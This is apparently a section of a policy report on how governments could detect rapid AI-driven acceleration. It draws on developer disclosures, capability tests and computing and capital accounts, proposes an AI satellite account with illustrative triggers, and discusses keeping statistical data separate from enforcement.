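Google DeepMind has given differing accounts of how much AI speeds up its own AI development. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). AI wrote most of its production code, but about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and it credited one model's above-trend score to more computing and organisational investment. Weeks later its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors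 a major factor in the lab's recent gains, as The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). AI's contribution may have grown in the meantime, or he may have been applying a looser standard, and a government relying on these statements couldn't tell which.

### Why a takeoff would still need chips

Researchers need computing to test their ideas. Kaplan, who stresses algorithms, still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

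Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more labour it would take to double the pace of AI progress, as Anthropic reports has happened. If better algorithms and growing training compute each supplied half of earlier progress, algorithmic progress would have to triple for total progress to double while compute grew at its old pace. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally in finding algorithms, tripling algorithmic progress with the same computing takes 3² = 9 times as much labour. Cotra estimates that the speed-up required four to nine times as much labour at its start and perhaps ten times as much now, because discoveries get harder.

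Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. This is weak support, since METR (2026) found in May that an earlier survey of Anthropic staff provided little evidence, partly because of its sample size and because well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

Extra computing may explain much of the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this equation:

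algorithmic progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45.

If computing power stays the same, ten times as much labour raises progress only about 3.5-fold, and the tenfold gain in the earlier accounting example would take about 66 times as much labour. A developer whose researchers became more productive would therefore have a strong reason to give them more computing power. Tadepalli calculates that if Anthropic did so in proportion to AI's help, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80 percent to less than half. But Anthropic could have taken that computing power from other uses, which would have left national investment unchanged.

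Using AI throughout the economy takes far more computing than research does, but here too better algorithms can delay the need for new capital. Suppose a country has 10 million AI chips, each able to do one office worker's job. If better algorithms let each chip do ten jobs, the country could do the work of 100 million office workers without buying more chips.

Investment would probably still follow. Each chip would be worth much more to its owner, so companies would bid up chip rents and order as many new chips as manufacturers could supply. Automating physical work would also require robots and other machinery. A takeoff that reached the wider economy should therefore show up in capital figures eventually, but its first months might not.

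### Comparing the three sources of warning

| | Capital accounts | Capability tests | Developers' disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | A year or more if hardware leads, using construction plans; late if software leads | Two to three months after progress doubles, in simulations | Potentially immediate, but the developer chooses when to publish |
| Reliability | Good for spending; poor for research output | Frequent false alarms | Hard to compare between companies |
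| Coverage | All companies in the country, but not what they use their chips for | Mostly released models | Internal models, at companies that choose to report |
| Independence | High; statisticians can check spending against imports and electricity use | High for released models; testing others needs the developer's consent | Low, unless outsiders have access and can publish what they find |

Capability tests can detect an acceleration in AI progress quickly, but they raise many false alarms. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the pace of progress and found that their method could usually detect it within two to three months. When they simulated steady progress, the method reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. If the pace of progress doubled in one period out of ten and the method always detected it, 100 periods would produce 10 true alarms and about 34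 false ones, so fewer than a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

Even a real acceleration may not be a takeoff. In the actual data, Ho and colleagues found that progress became 1.95 times as fast around April 2024, just short of their threshold of two. Epoch AI dates a similar but smaller acceleration to October 2024 in METR's measure of the length of tasks that models can complete. Both accelerations roughly coincide with the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained in a new way, rather than with AI taking over research.

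The tests also vary in how independent they are. Google DeepMind funded the work of Ho and colleagues, and two of its employees co-wrote it, but the code is public, so other researchers can rerun it.

Developers see an acceleration first, but they don't always report it promptly. Anthropic published its August estimate in September, but OpenAI didn't publish its loss figures until November, about nine months after the acceleration began. Chan and colleagues add that companies might understate automation because they fear government intervention. A company seeking investors has the opposite incentive. In its filing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI, defined as progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much.

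Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to its systems and data. Computing power may be the easiest thing for them to check. The company calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A government could compare how a developer says it uses its chips with the number it owns or rents.

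A takeoff that depended on building many more data centres would probably show up first in construction plans and capital accounts. If it began with better algorithms inside one developer, it would show up first in that developer's own data, then in outside tests once the company released the models or gave testers access. A developer that neither released its models nor gave testers access could hide such a takeoff until it needed more chips and power than it already had.

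## Setting up an AI account and deciding what a warning triggers

A satellite account regroups official data around one subject without changing GDP. BEA already compiles such accounts for subjects including tourism, outdoor recreation and the marine economy. An AI account would give a government regular figures to watch, but the government would also have to decide beforehand how to respond to them.

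### Three steps from products to jobs

Highfill and colleagues describe how BEA builds such an account from the supply and use tables:

1. Choose the product categories that belong to the subject.
2. Where a category also covers other things, isolate the relevant share.
3. Use the tables to work out value added, jobs and pay in each industry that makes the products.

The first step requires a definition of AI, and official definitions differ. The Census Bureau's definition includes predictive analytics and data analytics, which many companies used long before chatbots. The US patent office lists eight technologies, including AI hardware. A broad definition can hide a surge in output from the most advanced models. If the definition covers $500 billion of output and those models account for $50 billion, doubling their output raises the total by only 10 percent.

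Highfill and colleagues suggest starting with chip manufacturing, software publishing, computer and data services, and R&D. All of these include work unrelated to AI, so statisticians need the second step for each one.

In this invented example, data-processing companies produce $320 billion of data processing services, a category that includes cloud computing, and software publishers produce another $80 billion. Statisticians estimate that 25 percent of these services are AI.

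| $ billion, except jobs | Data-processing companies | Software publishers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of data processing services | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| AI part (25%) | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Value added by the AI part | 48 | 14 | 62 |
| Pay | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Jobs | 120,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |

The last three rows are calculated as if AI work resembled the rest of its industry. Data-processing companies add 60 cents of value and pay 20 cents to staff for each dollar of output, so the table applies the same ratios to their AI work. Those ratios could be badly wrong for AI. If AI computing uses half as many workers per dollar as other data processing, the first column should show about 69,000 jobs, not 120,000. Because the method also gives AI work the same capital share as its whole industry, the account couldn't show whether more of the income from AI work goes to owners and less to workers.

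An error in the 25 percent share would affect every figure below it. If the true share were 40 percent, value added would be $99 billion instead of $62 billion. Highfill and colleagues suggest estimating such shares from private market data, which can be expensive, or from the financial reports of listed companies such as Nvidia. Official statistics on occupations could provide a rough check, although data scientists also do work unrelated to AI. For software, company revenue may be the best starting point, because Carollo and colleagues find that AI model producers now account for a noticeable fraction of the industry's output. But unlisted developers don't have to publish their revenue.

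### BEA's promised figures

In June 2026 BEA promised experimental statistics that would cover data-centre construction, algorithm development, energy use and other activities, according to its director, Arora (2026). In late November BEA still listed the release as planned for 2026, and in early December the latest news on its home page did not include it. No official estimate of the size of the AI economy seems to be available yet.

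The new figures will probably have a different name. An executive order of 29 September told the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so BEA now refers to the "SI economy".

The BEA figures will also differ in scope from the $250 billion estimate for 2025. Korinek and McKelvey treat data centres and electricity as purchases from outside the AI sector, while Arora lists construction and energy use as part of AI production. Data-centre construction alone was running at $105 billion a year in October. A BEA figure well above $250 billion might therefore reflect a wider definition rather than faster growth.

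An early warning also needs a data series that continues to be published. BEA's digital economy account is an obvious model for an AI account, but the estimates listed on its page date from December 2023 and only run through 2022. A single experimental release on AI would show the sector's size but not its trend.

### What other proposals would add

Brookings proposes an interagency task force to oversee AI measurement, with NIST setting standards for counting AI use. It also proposes adding separate lines to the national accounts for AI-related chips, data-centre equipment and cloud infrastructure, and a category for the AI services that each industry buys. Korinek and McKelvey suggest building a satellite account from their measures of computing spending, capacity and quality-adjusted output. They would also make trained models a distinct asset category.

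Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, written for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, recommends adding AI questions to existing surveys and linking firms' answers to employment records. It also recommends more agreements for AI developers to share data with statistical agencies.

Outside the United States, Canada used its 2025 federal budget to announce *TechStat*, a Statistics Canada programme to measure how Canadians use AI and how it affects the economy, jobs and society. Britain's Office for National Statistics plans to produce a thematic AI account.

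The table compares these proposals. The entries on cost and law are partly inference.

| Proposal | Main addition | Main cost | What it needs in law |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEA's experimental statistics | Size of AI production | Staff and private data | Probably nothing new |
| Brookings | Usage standards; lines for AI investment and services | Coordination between agencies; reporting by AI providers | Nothing new if providers volunteer; a new law to compel them |
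| Korinek and McKelvey | Computing capacity, AI output and model capital | Regular data on chips, prices and model quality | Possibly a duty on developers to report how they use computing |
| Goldschlag | Annual AI questions; links to employment records | Staff to process more survey answers | Fewer barriers to sharing data |
| Statistics Canada | AI use and its effects | A new measurement programme | Existing powers to request data |

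New official surveys are slow to set up. Highfill and colleagues warn that changing government data collections to isolate AI would take "many years", and Korinek and McKelvey note that counting R&D as investment took decades from proposal to implementation. Adding a question to an existing survey is quicker. The Census Bureau's Annual Integrated Economic Survey, which also took over the bureau's survey of capital spending, is set to include questions about AI expenses in its 2025 wave. But by mid-2026 only the 2023 results had been published. At that pace, the first results on AI expenses would be published in about 2028.

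These proposals mostly concern production, use and jobs. A government that wanted to detect concentration would need to add data on ownership.

### The minimum for an early warning

A useful warning system could start with four series: the stock of AI computing, its split between training and inference, investment by owner and by user, and cross-border holdings. A quarterly form sent to every corporate group that owns or rents at least 10,000 H100 equivalents could supply most of this data. That threshold is less than 0.1 percent of the American capacity that Korinek and McKelvey estimate for 2025, so the survey could leave out small businesses and still cover most of the stock.

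Each owner would report who uses its chips, giving a table like this invented one:

| Thousand H100 equivalents | Used by developer X | Used by developer Y | Used by other domestic businesses | Used from abroad | Total owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud company A | 300 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| Cloud company B | 100 | 150 | 50 | 0 | 300 |
| Developer X | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Total used | 600 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 1,000 |

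Developer X owns 20 percent of the chips but uses 60 percent. Because each chip appears only once, the totals by owner and by user agree. Reporting the cost of newly installed chips in the same way would give investment by owner and by user.

Developers would also have to report how much of their computing goes to training, AI used for their own research, and inference for customers. Korinek and McKelvey, who had to assume an equal split, say better figures would be very valuable. They would also let statisticians see when a developer moves chips from serving customers to research.

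Cross-border holdings are harder to trace. If an American company sends $10 billion to a Dutch subsidiary, which uses it to build a data centre in Norway, BEA's current direct investment statistics record the money as going to the Netherlands. BEA is experimenting with ways to identify the final destination. Brookings proposes tables covering several countries, which would also show the foreign hardware and energy behind American AI services. A country that rents most of its computing from abroad could ask its own businesses what they use, but would need other governments' help to learn who owns the machines.

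### Tax forecasts and interest rates

Korinek and McKelvey argue that finance ministries need to track the AI sector's productive capacity, not just its revenue. Rich countries rely heavily on taxes on wages, so the central question is how fast AI will erode that tax base. They think a ministry that bases ten-year forecasts on conventional data will seriously underestimate the risk.

Suppose a country taxes labour income at 30 percent and capital income at 15 percent. If national income is 100 and labour receives 60 of it, the government collects 18 + 6 = 24. If labour's share falls to 50 percent, the government collects 15 + 7.5 = 22.5. The economy would have to grow by almost 7 percent to restore the lost revenue.

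Computing capacity that doubles every year doesn't show how soon this will happen, since that depends on how easily AI can replace workers. Such growth is a better reason to add a scenario to the forecast than to change the central estimate. The ministry could then prepare some of the responses that Korinek and McKelvey mention, such as a sovereign wealth fund or a "compute dividend" that shares the gains with the public.

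They also point out that nobody can predict what a tax on AI would raise without knowing how much there is to tax. A 5 percent tax on AI services would have raised $8.2 billion in 2025, based on their estimate of American revenue. Bontadini and colleagues' much lower estimate, which covers the whole world, implies at most $3.6 billion. Neither calculation accounts for companies avoiding the tax by moving their computing abroad.

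Central banks face a similar problem with the natural rate of interest, the rate at which the economy neither overheats nor slows. Korinek and McKelvey expect it to rise as AI investment absorbs more electricity, equipment and skilled labour, but they think conventional statistics will show this late and only faintly. Suppose the inflation-adjusted natural rate rises from 1 to 2 percent and the central bank targets 2 percent inflation. Its neutral policy rate should then rise from 3 to 4 percent. If the bank hasn't noticed the change, it will keep its rate at 3 percent and stimulate the economy by accident.

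The error could grow if AI became a close substitute for human work. AI prices might then fall more slowly, and growth that the statistics had missed could appear suddenly. But AI could also raise supply faster than demand and hold inflation down, and raising rates early would then be a mistake. Separate figures for data-centre construction and for inference would help a central bank judge whether AI was mainly using up resources or producing services. Central banks can also watch market interest rates, which are available daily.

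Data on AI use could also guide employment policy. Brookings suggests that a surge in AI use in one sector, such as legal services, could prompt retraining before jobs disappear. It also argues that if productivity and AI use rise together in an industry, technology is the likely cause. That inference is weaker, because a firm can adopt AI while cutting staff for other reasons.

### An illustrative set of triggers

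The weaker the evidence, the less harm a response should do if the alarm is false. An extra survey would do little harm, whereas a new tax or an order to stop training could do a lot. This scheme is only an illustration, and its thresholds would need testing on past data.

| Response | Trigger | What the government does |
|---|---|---|
| Closer data collection | AI computing capacity or data-centre investment at least 50 percent higher than a year earlier | Surveys large owners and users every quarter |
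| Fiscal planning | Labour's share of income, before and after depreciation, at least two points lower than two years earlier | Publishes forecasts with a shrinking wage base; drafts tax laws without passing them |
| Competition review | One corporate group owns or uses more than half of AI computing capacity | The competition authority collects its own evidence |
| Safety review | Outside evaluators find that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at a developer | A safety body examines the developer's models and use of computing |

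The triggers are independent of one another. A merger could justify a competition review even if investment was flat.

The first trigger has already been met. Peck's data show that data-centre construction in October was 94 percent higher than a year earlier, and Korinek and McKelvey estimate that computing capacity more than tripled in 2024 and again in 2025. Peck's data also show data-centre construction overtaking office construction in April 2025, but that crossover would be a poor trigger because a fall in office construction alone could cause it.

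The second condition may have been met. Employees' share of gross income has fallen by more than two percentage points since 2024, but a government should also check their share of income after depreciation and wait for revisions. AI may not be the cause, but that matters less for tax planning, because a smaller wage share reduces revenue either way.

The government can't apply the competition trigger, since no official series shows who uses the country's AI computing. Whether the safety trigger is met depends on how the government treats uncertainty. METR's best estimate for Anthropic in October put AI's own contribution below a doubling, but the range included one. The government would have to decide in advance whether a best estimate is enough, because otherwise it could dispute the rule whenever it disliked the result.

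### When companies and officials watch the same number

Companies may change what they report once the numbers have consequences. A developer that uses 52 percent of the country's computing could move some of it to an affiliate to stay below half, or label its research as customer service. Counting whole corporate groups would stop companies from using affiliates this way. Statisticians could also compare reports with electricity use. If a company reports 100,000 chips that each draw 1.25 kilowatts, including cooling, its data centre should draw about 125 megawatts. If it draws 250 megawatts, the company would need to explain the difference.

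Because such checks are imperfect, crossing a threshold should start a review rather than impose an automatic penalty. Companies would then have less to gain from staying just below the threshold.

Rewording a survey question can also set off a false alarm. In November 2025 the Census Bureau stopped asking firms whether they used AI "in the production of goods and services" and began asking about "any business function". Goldschlag reports that the share answering yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. A trigger set at 15 percent would have gone off because of the new wording. Asking some firms the old question and others the new one for a few months would show how much of a change was real.

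Another objection is that statistical agencies could lose their neutrality. If BEA's figure could set off an investigation of a powerful company, the company and politicians would have reason to press for a convenient definition. An order to leave out rented servers would change the figure, though replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" needn't. BEA should therefore publish its definitions, margins of error and release dates in advance, and have no say in the response. Another body, such as a budget office or competition authority, could set the thresholds and explain its decisions.

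### Keeping statistics separate from enforcement

Statistical agencies often promise that they won't use companies' answers against them. Statistics Canada stated in a June 2026 notice, republished by Feedbagel, that the information it requests will be "used solely for statistical and research purposes". American law also restricts the use of confidential survey answers. If a developer reported using 60 percent of the country's AI computing, the statistical agency generally couldn't pass the form to a competition authority. Because the published table would cover so few companies, confidentiality rules might also prevent the agency from publishing the exact share.

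Removing this protection would make enforcement easier but would give companies a strong reason to understate their computing. It could also make other businesses less willing to answer surveys unrelated to AI.

A safer arrangement would let data flow only from the regulator to statisticians. The regulator would collect what it needed under its own legal powers and could share those records, but statisticians wouldn't give it companies' survey answers. Statisticians could publish a broad warning that AI computing had become highly concentrated, and the regulator would then have to establish which company was responsible.

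A regulator that gathered its own evidence after a warning would have to ask some companies for the same information twice. If statisticians published the warning in April and the regulator needed six months to gather the evidence, its review couldn't begin in earnest until October. Without the legal power to demand the data, the regulator might have to wait years for a new law, so a government should pass that law before the regulator needs it.
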